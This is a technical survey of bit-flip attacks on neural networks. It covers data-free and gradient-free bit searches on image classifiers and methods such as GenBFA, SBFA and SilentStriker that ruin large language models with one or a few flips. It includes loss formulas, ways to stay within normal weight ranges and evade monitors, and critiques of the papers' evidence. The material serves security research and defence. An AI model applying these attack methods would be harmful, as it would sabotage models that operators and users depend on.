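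Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report that one flip in a quantized model file reduced a language model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. Their mathematical analysis uses 16-bit weights as its example, so it offers little guidance on 4-bit or 8-bit weights. They also found smaller models more vulnerable, whereas Guo and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and the number of destructive bits. In BF16 on MMLU, 15 candidates were destructive in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 53 in the 1.7-billion model and 40 in the 14-billion model. Because results vary this much within one model family, it is risky to judge a format from a single model.

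## 2021 to 2025: searches that need less data and less computation

Progressive bit search, the 2019 method, needs a network's exact weights, a batch of images like those it classifies, and a new gradient computation for every flip. From 2021 on, researchers replaced the images with synthetic ones, cut the gradient computations to one, and finally chose which bits to flip using only the weights.

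The original search took only 2 to 22 seconds per network on one graphics card in the tests for *ZeBRA*, so an attacker gains more from not needing images, which may be private, than from saving computation.

### Pictures made from the network's own statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which store the mean and standard deviation of the values that passed through them during training. The model file includes these statistics, which roughly describe the training images.

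ZeBRA, which Park, Kwon and colleagues developed, turns these statistics into replacement pictures. It starts with random noise, gives each noise picture a random class, and runs the pictures through the network. It then measures how far the result is from what real pictures would produce:

synthesis loss = α × (error on the assigned classes) + β × Σ over layers [(mean − stored mean)² + (deviation − stored deviation)²]

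The constants α and β set the balance between the two parts. Gradient descent lowers this loss by changing the pixels while the weights stay fixed. The finished pictures look nothing like photographs, but the network processes them much like real pictures of the same class. ZeBRA then runs progressive bit search on a batch of 64. If the search reaches its flip limit without destroying the network's accuracy, ZeBRA makes a new batch and starts again.

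Both parts of the loss reduce the number of flips needed. On an 8-bit ResNet-20, 40 flips chosen with plain noise did not destroy the network. At the best settings tried, the search needed an average of 22 flips with the class term alone, 13 with the statistics term alone and 11 with both.

Park and colleagues compared real and synthetic pictures in 50 runs on each of several 8-bit networks:

| Network | Flips with real pictures: fewest / average | Flips with synthetic pictures: fewest / average |
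|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 8 / 30.3 | 8 / 10.5 |
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 5 / 8.1 | 6 / 7.2 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 2 / 8.4 | 4 / 4.7 |
| MobileNetV2 (ImageNet) | 1 / 2.7 | 1 / 1.7 |

The synthetic pictures gave lower averages, but the best real batches did equally well or better. Part of the advantage probably comes from retrying, since ZeBRA can discard a bad batch, whereas each run with real pictures was limited to its first batch. An attacker with plenty of real pictures could also retry.

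One flip was sometimes enough to destroy MobileNetV2's accuracy because some of its layers process each channel (one map of feature values) separately, and the next layer mixes all the channels. A flip that makes one channel's values very large therefore affects every channel one layer later.

The runs in the table used some real data, because Park and colleagues relied on real validation images to decide when to stop. When they measured accuracy on synthetic images instead, it fell faster than the true accuracy, so the search stopped too early. On ResNet-50, it stopped after an average of 4.4 flips, leaving accuracy at 12.3% instead of below 0.2%. A real attacker could add a few flips as a margin but could not check the result.

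Ghavami and colleagues published a similar method, BDFA, a month later. In their main result, 4 flips reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.96% to 13.94%, still well above the 1% expected from guessing among the hundred classes. After 30 flips, the attack did slightly better with synthetic pictures than with real ones in one of four comparisons and worse in the other three.

Both methods depend on batch normalization, which vision transformers usually lack. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv later reported a test on a vision transformer in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*. Ten flips chosen with ZeBRA caused a relative accuracy drop of 46%, compared with 91% for ten flips chosen with real pictures. The lack of batch normalization may explain the difference.

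### One gradient computation for full-precision networks

Flipping one top exponent bit can destroy the accuracy of an FP32 network, but testing every weight to find the most damaging flip takes far too long in a large network. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (Levy, Benedek and Sharif, 2024) ranks all the weights after computing the gradient once.

A weight's gradient predicts the effect of a small change in that weight. But flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128, so a large weight moves much farther than a small one. Ranking weights by gradient alone ignores this difference. For example, if weight A is 0.01 with a gradient of 0.5 and weight B is 0.2 with a gradient of 0.1, A ranks higher, but the flip would move B twenty times as far.

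Levy and colleagues therefore calculate the gradient of the bit itself. The bit adds 128 to the exponent, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂b = g × 128 × ln 2 × w

The factor 128 × ln 2 is the same for every weight, so the method ranks weights by the size of g × w. This is 0.005 for A and 0.02 for B, so B ranks higher. Like progressive bit search, the method skips flips that should lower the loss.

The score improves the ranking but is still a local estimate. The formula predicts the effect of changing the weight by about 89 times its value, while the flip changes it by about 3.4 × 10^38 times its value. The slope of the loss at a weight of 0.2 is a poor guide to the loss at a weight of 10^37. The method probably works because so many exponent flips are destructive that the score only has to rule out the harmless ones. For example, a weight whose input is zero for every picture in the batch has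 a gradient of zero, so it ranks last.

Levy and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST digits, with a large VGG network and a small network of about 50,000 weights. They repeated each attack 15 times with different batches of 128 images. One flip caused an average relative accuracy drop of 0.82 in the VGG network, which left about 18% accuracy, and 0.87 in the small network. Exhaustive search, which they ran only on the small network, reached 0.88 with one flip but had to test each weight separately. Using the score therefore did nearly the same damage with a tiny fraction of the computation. The result on the small network is weak evidence of how close the score comes to the best flip in a large one.

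Flipping 35 bits chosen by exhaustive search produced an accuracy drop of 0.97, which left the network less accurate than guessing, but flipping 140 bits produced a drop of only 0.89. Levy and colleagues explain that the search ranks each bit by the effect of flipping it alone, so flips made together can counteract one another.

Their comparison with random flips is harder to interpret. One random flip caused no measurable damage in either network. But in the MNIST networks that Hong and colleagues tested, about half the weights were vulnerable to a flip of the top exponent bit, so 15 random flips of that bit would be very unlikely to all be harmless. The random baseline may have flipped a different bit, such as the sign bit, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the score.

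A stealthier version of the attack kept the altered weights within the network's original range. A single flip then had no effect, and it took 140 flips to lower the VGG network's accuracy by 0.88. Computing gradients more often again made the attack more effective. Seventy flips chosen in one round lowered accuracy by only 0.08, while seventy chosen over ten rounds lowered it by 0.84. The range limit makes an FP32 network behave more like a quantized one.

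### Choosing sign bits by size and position

Deep Neural Lesion (DNL), a method by Galil and colleagues, needs neither pictures nor gradients. It flips the sign bits of the weights with the largest magnitude in the first ten layers. In convolutional layers, it flips the sign of at most one weight per kernel, the small grid of weights that a layer slides across the picture.

A second-order estimate of the loss explains why size matters. In a trained network, the gradient is close to zero, so the main effect of changing a weight by Δw is ½·h·(Δw)², where h is the rate at which the gradient changes. Flipping the sign turns w into −w, a change of −2w, so

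change in loss ≈ ½ × h × (2w)² = 2·h·w²

If h is similar throughout a layer, the largest weight does the most harm.

The limit of one flip per kernel prevents flips from cancelling. For example, a kernel with the weights 1 and −1 detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour. On an evenly lit area where both pixels are 0.8, its output is 0. Flipping the second sign gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the kernel now responds to brightness everywhere. Flipping the first sign as well gives −0.8 + 0.8 = 0, and the kernel detects edges again, but in the opposite direction. The same thing happened in MobileNetV3-Large, where two flips caused an accuracy drop of 81%. A third flip in an already altered kernel reduced the drop to 47%, while a third flip in another kernel raised it to 94%.

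The restriction to early layers matters most in networks whose largest weights are near the end, such as ShuffleNetV2:

| Layers DNL could alter in ShuffleNetV2 | Relative accuracy drop after 1 flip | After 2 flips | After 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.39% |
| first 100 | 0.19% | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| first 10 | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| first only | 59.5% | 53.7% | 88.5% |
| last 5 | 0.03% | 0.19% | 1.14% |

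Hong and colleagues had found that flipping sign bits did no serious harm to FP32 networks, but they tested this only on small MNIST classifiers. Most sign bits are harmless in larger networks too. Galil and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet networks and found that flipping 100,000 random sign bits had little effect on many of them, although 16 lost at least half their accuracy.

A second version, 1P-DNL, runs one random input through the network and computes one set of gradients. It scores each weight by

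score = |w| + |g·w + ½·g²·w²|

where g is the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs and g² stands in for h. The extra pass helped some networks greatly and others not at all:

| Network (ImageNet) | Drop with DNL: 1 flip / 10 flips | Drop with 1P-DNL: 1 flip / 10 flips |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 99.7% / 99.7% | 99.7% / 99.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.7% / 51.9% | 99.4% / 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 5.4% / 61.1% | 24.0% / 99.9% |
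| ResNet-152 | 2.1% / 32.4% | 2.1% / 32.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 3.5% / 90.7% | 1.5% / 12.8% |

After ten flips, 42 of the 48 networks had lost more than 60% of their accuracy with either version. Only 13 networks with DNL and 19 with 1P-DNL had lost more than 99%, which left them close to guessing. More flips did not always do more damage, and an attacker who never runs the altered network would not notice when they did less. With 1P-DNL, EfficientNet-B1 had lost 99.7% of its accuracy after six flips but only 12.9% after seven.

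The published figures for DNL on ResNet-50 conflict, with a drop of 99.7% after eight flips in the comparison with other attacks but 40.8% in the list of all 48 networks. The comparison also appears twice with nearly identical figures, labelled once as INT8 and once as full precision. A sign-bit flip has different effects in the two formats, so these figures are weak evidence about INT8 networks.

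Galil and colleagues conclude that sign flips usually do more harm than exponent flips in image models, but their results are mixed. Ten exponent flips did more damage than sign flips to ResNet-18 but less to ResNet-50. The method tends to choose large weights, which may make exponent flips less damaging, because the top exponent bit is already 1 in a weight of magnitude 2 or more, and flipping it makes the weight tiny.

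The same ranking can guide a defence. Protecting the 1% of weights with the highest scores reduced the damage caused by ten flips chosen with progressive bit search, from 89% to zero in ResNet-18 and from 99.9% to 44% in MobileNetV2. A similar defence had failed against DeepHammer, but it covered only the bits found in ten earlier searches, whereas 1% of ResNet-18 is about 100,000 weights. An attacker who can flip more than ten bits might still succeed.

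DNL also works on language models. Two sign flips reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to 0%. Four flips chosen with 1P-DNL reduced the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-4B by 95%.

All these methods still require reading the weights. CoarseHammer, the attack in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, needs only the architecture. It targets the small groups of numbers that quantization leaves at high precision, such as biases and normalization weights, and can use a flip in any of their bits. In simulations where every flip landed in these groups, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in at least 81.5% of runs on each of ten models. The median successful run took at most 24 flips, though the attack often needs more flips than methods that read the weights.

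### Why flip counts are hard to compare

Hector and colleagues showed in 2022 that the flip count also depends heavily on how the network was trained, although these papers usually present a lower count as the sign of a better search. They trained ResNet-20 and VGG-11 five times each on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights, then ran progressive bit search on each trained network with five different batches. For each architecture, the table gives the lowest and highest average flip count among the five trained networks.

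| Accuracy the attack had to reach | Flips for ResNet-20 | Flips for VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

Most of the flips for VGG-11 went into reducing accuracy from 25% to 11%, when the network was already useless. The number of flips needed for this last stretch also varied the most. Hector and colleagues therefore recommend giving the attacker a fixed number of flips, or at least reporting results for several accuracy levels.

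Changing the learning rate, the size of the steps in training, made no difference to the number of flips needed for ResNet-20 but shifted it by about 45 for a fully connected network, which has no convolutional layers. The random distribution used for the initial weights hardly mattered for the two convolutional networks.

Results from a single unusual network can also be misleading. A VGG-11 published by He and colleagues needed only 10 bit flips to destroy its accuracy. Each of its layers had one weight with a magnitude near 3, and the rest were close to zero. Because the largest weight sets the layer's scale factor, flipping any sign bit in the layer changed a weight by about 3, far more than in a typical VGG-11.

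A high flip count may also result from a poor choice of bits. Hector and colleagues added one convolutional layer to the front of their fully connected network. Progressive bit search put almost all its flips in the last layer, but when they restricted it to the first layer, it reduced accuracy to 20% with over 50 fewer flips. Without the convolutional layer, the same restriction made the attack much weaker.

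A fair comparison runs every search on the same trained weights with the same stopping rule, and repeats this over several training runs and batches. To test a defence, researchers should also try attacks limited to single layers. *ZeBRA* meets some of these conditions by comparing real and synthetic pictures on the same networks over 50 runs, but it includes only one trained copy of each network.

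The comparison by Galil and colleagues is less reliable. It lists DeepHammer's relative accuracy drop on ResNet-50 as 75.4%, but that is the drop in percentage points. Accuracy fell from 75.56% to 0.17%, a relative drop of 99.8%. The counts below come from different networks and stopping rules, so they only roughly indicate each method's strength.

| Method | Data needed | Gradients needed | Format tested | Cost of the search | Flips to collapse |
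|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | batch of real pictures | none | FP32 | one test per weight | 1 on a small MNIST network |
| Progressive bit search | batch of real pictures | for every flip | 4 to 8 bits | one gradient computation and one test per layer for each flip | ResNet-50: median of 11 in 2019, average of 8.4 in the ZeBRA tests |
| ZeBRA | none; real pictures for the stopping rule in the main tests | for every flip and for making pictures | 4 to 8 bits | as above, plus making pictures | ResNet-50: average of 4.7 |
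| BDFA | none | for every flip and for making pictures | 8 bits | as above, plus making pictures | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100: 3.6% accuracy left after 30 |
| Impactful Bit-Flip Search | batch of real pictures | once | FP32 | one forward and one backward pass | 1 on MNIST, with up to about 18% accuracy left |
| DNL | none | none | mainly FP32 | sorting weights by size | ViT-Tiny: 1; ResNet-50: 8 or more than 10, depending on the table |
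| 1P-DNL | one random input | once | mainly FP32 | one forward and one backward pass | ResNet-50: 1; ResNet-152: more than 10 |
| CoarseHammer | none; no weights either | none | quantized, with some high-precision numbers | no search for individual bits | median of at most 24 in successful runs |

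## 2024 to 2026: finding destructive bits in language models

In simulated attacks published since late 2024, an attacker who knows a large language model's weights can ruin the model with a few bit flips, and often with one. The attacker first has to find the right bits among tens of billions. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, compared with about 138 million in the largest image classifiers from the earlier experiments. Researchers had expected this scale and redundancy to make language models robust, as Guo and colleagues recount.

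A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. Most of the weights are in a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In the models Xu and colleagues attacked, each block has four weight matrices for attention and three for the feed-forward part.

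### Why the earlier search is slow

Progressive bit search ranks all the bits, tests the best candidate from each layer, flips one bit and repeats. For an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B, each round has to rank about 64 billion bits. The model has 32 blocks with seven weight matrices each, so testing one candidate per matrix takes 224 trials per flip, compared with 21 for ResNet-18. Each trial runs text through 8 billion weights. The search also needs so much memory that Guo and colleagues had to process one example at a time.

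Testing every weight directly would take too long. When Guo and colleagues tested flips in Qwen3-14B, which has 14.8 billion weights, each question took roughly 0.08 seconds on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, flipping one bit in each weight in turn and asking one question after each flip would take about 37 years.

The old method is slow but can still work. With three bit flips, Guo and colleagues' own version of it reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0% on MMLU, a four-choice test. On other tests, it stopped early or needed many more flips.

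### What collapse means for a text model

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ))

where p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among ten tokens each time.

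Xu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 19.5 for the 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. After 50 destructive bit flips, the perplexity rose to about 550,000. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model did worse because it gave high probabilities to wrong tokens.

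Benchmark scores can also fall further for language models than for image classifiers, because a ruined language model can write something that isn't an answer at all. A ruined classifier still names a class for every picture and is right about as often as a guess. Guo and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a model that always answered "A" would score about 25% on MMLU, while one that wrote nonsense would score 0%. A score far below guessing therefore usually means the model has stopped giving usable answers.

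Neither measure is enough alone, because a model that gives a correct answer in the wrong format also scores zero, and perplexity does not measure whether the model's statements are true. The output is often the clearest evidence. One of the ruined models in Xu and colleagues' tests responded to a question about the tallest mountain in the world with a string of punctuation marks, word fragments and names from computer programs.

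### GenBFA: from thousands of flips to three

Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) produced that output in *GenBFA* with an attack that narrowed the search in stages. They call the whole procedure *AttentionBreaker*, which was also the paper's first title, and its last stage GenBFA.

The procedure first gives each weight a score that combines the size of its gradient, g, with the size of the weight itself, w:

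score = α × |g| + (1 − α) × |w|

The sizes of the gradient and the weight are on a common scale, and α sets the balance between them. The gradient alone is a poor guide to a change as large as a sign-bit flip. The weight's size is a rough indicator of its importance. A sign-bit flip moves all 8-bit weights that share a scale factor by the same distance, so a weight's size does not measure how far the flip would move it.

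The attacker then ranks the layers by flipping the sign bits of the highest-scoring weights in one layer, measuring the loss, and restoring the weights before moving on to the next. The candidate weights come from the layers where the flips do the most harm. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these steps narrowed 8 billion weights to 5,872 that destroyed the model when flipped together.

GenBFA then shrinks the set with an evolutionary algorithm. Suppose flipping bits in weights A to F together ruins the model. The algorithm creates variants that leave out some of these weights, such as A, B and D, or B, C, D and F. It tests each variant, keeps those that still do enough damage, and combines and trims them to make the next generation. If B and D are enough, the algorithm drops the other four. Because it tests flips together, it also detects when two of them cancel out, which a ranking of single bits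 cannot do.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the algorithm narrowed a set of 5,872 weights to three. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, flipping one bit in each lowered MMLU accuracy from 67% to 0% and raised perplexity from 12.6 to about 470,000. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, required four flips. Das and colleagues made the flips in software.

Xu and colleagues later ran GenBFA on five models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using 50 flips for INT8 and 100 for FP4. Every model scored 0% on all three of their benchmarks in both formats. These runs confirm that the method destroys language models, but they used far more than the three flips in the original result, so they don't show that three are usually enough.

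### SBFA: one flip within the normal range

Guo and colleagues wanted to ruin a model with a single flip that a check for abnormal weights would miss. Their attack, SBFA, considers a flip only if the altered weight stays between the smallest and largest weights of its layer. It ranks weights by a measure called ImpactScore:

ImpactScore = |g| × largest change that one permitted flip can cause

In the paper's example, a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and one FP16 weight is 0.5. Flipping its top exponent bit would give 32,768, far outside that range. Flipping its sign bit gives −0.5, a change of 1.0. This is the largest permitted change, so the weight's ImpactScore is 1.0 × |g|.

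The best flip is sometimes in the exponent rather than the sign bit. A BF16 weight of 0.001 has the exponent bits 01110101. Flipping the fifth bit multiplies the weight by 2^8, giving about 0.256, which is still within the range. This moves the weight by 0.255, while a sign flip would move it by only 0.002. A weight of 0.1 in the same layer can move by at most 0.2 without leaving the range. Some tiny weights can therefore change more than larger ones, which helps explain why 500 sign flips had left an FP32 language model almost unharmed.

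SBFA computes gradients on 200 examples and looks for the 100 weights with the highest scores. It avoids scoring most of the others by using a skipping search, which sorts each layer's weights by gradient size and starts with the largest. A permitted flip can't change a weight by more than the width of the layer's range, so multiplying the gradient by that width gives an upper limit on the score. Suppose the range is 2 wide and the lowest score in the current top 100 is 0.30. A weight with a gradient of 0.20 could score up to 0.40, so the search computes its score. A weight with a gradient of 0.14 could score at most 0.28, and the weights after it have even smaller gradients, so the search can skip them all without missing any that belong in the top 100.

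On Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of scores from 14.8 billion to 15,569. ImpactScore doesn't measure whether a flip would raise or lower the loss, so the attacker tests each of the 100 candidates on 100 questions and keeps the one that lowers accuracy most. On one A100, the search took 12 minutes for Qwen3-1.7B and 18 minutes for Qwen3-14B. Testing the candidates took more than 70% of that time. If one flip is not enough, the attacker recomputes the gradients and repeats the search.

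In BF16, one flip reduced all seven models to 0% on both MMLU, where they had scored between 53% and 77%, and the two-choice test SST-2, where they had scored between 83% and 96%. Results varied more when the search could change only 8-bit weights. Seven flips reduced Gemma3-12B from 98% to 43% on SST-2, which is no better than guessing but not the complete failure seen elsewhere. The figures are the best of three runs, so a single run may do less damage.

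Guo and colleagues report that SBFA needs one flip where GenBFA needed three or four. The comparison gives SBFA an advantage, because in these tests it could also alter the parameters that remain in BF16, whereas GenBFA targeted quantized weights. Even so, fewer than three flips are probably enough for 8-bit weights. SBFA found two bits in the 8-bit weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly newer version of GenBFA's main target, either of which could ruin the model's MMLU score by itself.

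In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the destructive bits were in one feed-forward matrix of the second block. To test whether protecting this most vulnerable matrix would help, Guo and colleagues excluded it from the search. They still found 18 single-bit flips that each reduced accuracy to nearly zero, mostly in the corresponding matrix of the first block.

An attacker may not know what a model's users will ask, so it matters whether a flip found with one task also damages others. Guo and colleagues chose flips on MMLU in two BF16 models and tested them on three other tasks:

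| Task | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before / after | Qwen3-8B, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89% / 0% | 95% / 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23% / 0% | 62% / 0% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 79% / 32% | 83% / 41% |

The damage carried over to all three tasks, but on ARC-Easy both models still scored above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. This may be partly due to the scoring. The evaluation software that Guo and colleagues used normally selects the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. If they kept that setting, a model that could no longer write an answer would still pick one of the options each time.

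*Invisible Hands* (2025) describes a search that needs neither gradients nor data from the victim's task. The search first ranks the layers by their sensitivity to corrupted bits, then ranks the weights within the most sensitive layer. The paper also reports that the same flip locations work across different tasks.

Guo and colleagues tested SBFA in software and did not check whether Rowhammer could flip the bits it selected. A single flip is much easier to arrange than DeepHammer's chains of up to 24 flips, but the attacker still needs a matching weak cell. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in BF16, the search found 52 bits that could each ruin the MMLU score, so an attacker has 52 chances of finding a match.

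### A claim of false, weak and harmful answers from one bit

Yan and colleagues reported in October 2025 that a single bit flip can change the content of a model's output as well as its performance. They studied Qwen and DeepSeek models stored as GGUF files, a common format for running language models on ordinary computers, and sorted the faulty output into three kinds: factual errors ("artificial flawed intelligence"), poor reasoning ("artificial weak intelligence") and harmful content ("artificial bad intelligence").

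Their search tool, BitSifter, measures how much each flip changes the model's predictions:

sensitivity of bit i = average over inputs of D(predictions after the flip, predictions before)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If a model gave one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and a flip swapped the two, D would be about 1.76. If the flip only changed them to 0.85 and 0.15, D would be about 0.01.

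BitSifter keeps the most sensitive 0.01% of bits and narrows them to about 1,000 by checking their gradients and the model's answers to 100 trigger questions. It then ranks these bits for each kind of faulty output and keeps the top five for each, or 15 in all.

It is unclear how the first step could finish. Yan and colleagues recognise that checking the bits one by one is impractical, but their sampling only reduces the number of inputs per bit, so every bit must still be checked. A model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights has 24 billion bits. At the speed Guo and colleagues measured for a model of about that size, running one input per bit would take more than forty years.

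Three language models judged the outputs and debated their disagreements. They found harmful content in 91.2% of the samples for the bits chosen to produce it, factual or logical errors in 85.6% for the second group of bits, and weakened knowledge or reasoning in 78.3% for the third. Harmful output was most common after flips in the attention matrices, and factual errors were most common after flips in the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Flips in the file's header and metadata left the model unable to run.

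These results are weak evidence about single flips. Yan and colleagues mention "500-bit flip units" when describing their tests but don't explain the term, so some of the damage may come from hundreds of flips. They also write that flips in the output layer were the most likely to weaken reasoning, citing a share of 0.683, but their table gives that figure for the feed-forward matrices and 0.537 for the output layer. Flipping the bits chosen for harmful content also reduced average accuracy to 5.2%, so the flips badly damaged the model as well as making its output harmful. In the most striking example, a model with one flipped bit replied that humans should be exterminated, but a single reply does not show how often the flip has this effect.

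In the language model studies described here, only Yan and colleagues claim a Rowhammer attack on a real machine. They targeted a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and report flipping a chosen bit in about 32 seconds. Their evidence does not fit what is known about Rowhammer. They report at most about 480 accesses per second, or roughly 15 per 32-millisecond refresh round, while even very sensitive chips need thousands of accesses per round. They also count more than 60,000 flips for a single target bit, although a flipped cell stays flipped until something rewrites it. They say their attacker has no administrator rights, but two of their three methods for locating a weight in physical memory require such rights on current Linux systems, and the third requires a machine prepared in advance. The claim needs independent replication before it can be treated as a demonstrated attack.

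### SilentStriker: wrong answers in readable text

Anyone who asks a model a few questions will notice if it produces gibberish or scores 0%. This includes a model attacked with SBFA, whose single flip is hidden only from someone who inspects the range of the weights.

Some attacks use flips to control a model's output instead. PrisonBreak disables a model's safety training, BitHydra makes a model produce endless output, and TFL makes a model give outputs the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues designed SilentStriker to make a model fail at its tasks while still writing readable text, so that users take its errors for ordinary mistakes.

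Most attacks raise the cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise in training. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so it rises too, and the text breaks down. SilentStriker therefore needs a loss that degrades the content of an answer without damaging its grammar.

Xu and colleagues first let the unaltered model answer a few simple questions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then delete the words that mainly hold a sentence together, such as prepositions, articles and conjunctions. For the question about the tallest mountain, the remaining key words are "Everest", "Nepal", "Himalayas", "Mount", "Tibet", "border" and "located". The attack looks for flips that minimise

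loss = (total probability of the key tokens over all positions in the answer)² + perplexity

The first term penalises the model for using the words of its original answer, and the second penalises unnatural text. Squaring the total penalises high probabilities disproportionately. For example, a total of 6 adds 36 to the loss, while a total of 1 adds 1.

The search is a variant of progressive bit search that flips ten bits per round instead of one. In each matrix, it takes the ten weights with the largest gradients, flips the bit in each that changes the weight most, and tests the ten flips together. It then keeps the ten flips from the matrix where they lowered the loss most. Five rounds give the 50 flips for INT8, and ten rounds give the 100 for FP4.

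On the 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20 flips chosen over two rounds markedly reduced accuracy, but 20 or even 50 flips chosen in one round did not. The attack needs little data. Two questions worked much better than one, but using up to 20 brought almost no further gain. Xu and colleagues ran the experiments on five A100 GPUs but do not report how long the search took.

The next table shows the effect of 50 flips on this model. It includes versions of SilentStriker with only one of the two loss terms. GPT-4o scored naturalness from 0 to 100.

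| Attack | Accuracy on GSM8K | Naturalness on GSM8K | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.7% | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| GenBFA | 0% | 0 | 550,000 |
| SilentStriker | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| SilentStriker, key-token term only | 0% | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| SilentStriker, perplexity term only | 63.1% | 65.2 | 14.1 |

The attack needs both terms. With only the key-token term, the model's writing became incoherent. With only the perplexity term, the flips barely affected accuracy and made the model slightly better at predicting WikiText.

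SilentStriker had similar effects on the other four models. All the figures below are for INT8, with values before and after 50 flips.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Naturalness on GSM8K | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 72.3% / 12.3% | 78.1 / 60.5 | 24.7 / 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% / 8.7% | 83.4 / 66.8 | 23.9 / 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2% / 0% | 91.2 / 60.8 | 28.1 / 114.2 |
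| QwQ-32B | 94.7% / 9.1% | 83.8 / 61.2 | 11.0 / 65.7 |

The attack also caused damage outside mathematics. The five 8-bit models scored between 1.7% and 12.6% after the attack on TriviaQA and on DROP, a test of reading comprehension. The flips were chosen using simple questions from various fields, so their effect carried over to tasks that the search had not used.

The evidence that the text stays natural is weaker. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the text, telling it to be as generous as possible and to ignore whether the text was true, logical or coherent. Their rules allow a score between 60 and 80 for ungrammatical or meaningless text if some words or phrases are recognisable. After the attack, the 8-bit models scored between 52 and 76 across the three benchmarks. These scores rule out gibberish but do not show that the text would seem natural to a reader.

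The attacked Llama model's sample outputs vary in plausibility. When asked for the tallest mountain, it fluently named Mauna Kea in Hawaii instead of Everest, which a user might believe. When asked for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was itself looking for a simple answer and hoped for something like 0.7 or 1.2 degrees, which a user would probably notice was wrong.

SilentStriker could evade a monitor that only looks for garbled text, but an operator who regularly asks the model questions with known answers would need only a few dozen to detect the fall in accuracy from 66% to 8%.

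Xu and colleagues simulated the flips, assuming a white-box attacker who can flip chosen bits in a phone or another small device without ECC. Their fifty flips are more than twice the longest chain in DeepHammer's live attacks, and the search does not check the chosen bits against a flip profile. It also puts ten flips at a time into one matrix without ensuring that they fall on separate memory pages, a restriction DeepHammer had to meet. An attacker would probably have to adapt the search to the memory chip, which might increase the number of flips needed.

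### Reasoning models and mixtures of experts

SilentStriker reduced the accuracy of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B, to below 10% on GSM8K. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which in principle gives them a chance to catch errors. But the same damaged weights produce both the steps and the final answer, so checking its own work gives a model little protection.

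A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so a flip in one expert has no effect on tokens that other experts process. Xu and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They add that systems short of memory may keep moving experts in and out of it. This would make a particular weight hard for an attacker to locate, and reloading a clean copy of the expert would undo the flip.

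However, mixture-of-experts models are not immune. Galil and colleagues ruined one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with two sign flips. In these models, every token passes through the same attention and normalization parameters, whichever experts it uses, so an attacker can target those parameters instead of the experts.

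## Why a few weights matter so much in language models

Setting thousands of a language model's weights to zero can leave its answers almost unchanged, yet flipping a single bit has ruined models with billions of weights. Redundancy limits the damage only while the error stays small compared with everything else the model is adding up. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, the sum that uses this weight changes by

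error = input × Δw

An error can therefore become large in two ways. A flip in a high exponent bit can make an ordinary weight so large that its product far exceeds all the others, as in the FP32 image classifiers of 2019. A flip can also hit a weight that receives an exceptionally large input, in which case a change of normal size is enough. The single flips that SBFA found keep the weight within its layer's normal range, and GenBFA's three flips are in 8-bit weights, so neither attack can depend on enormous weights. Research on the inner workings of language models offers an explanation for why these flips do so much damage.

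### One weight in Llama-7B

Yu, Wang and colleagues looked for weights that a model cannot work without in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). They set weights in Llama-7B to zero and tested the model on seven benchmarks, where guessing would score about 30% on average. In one of them, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage.

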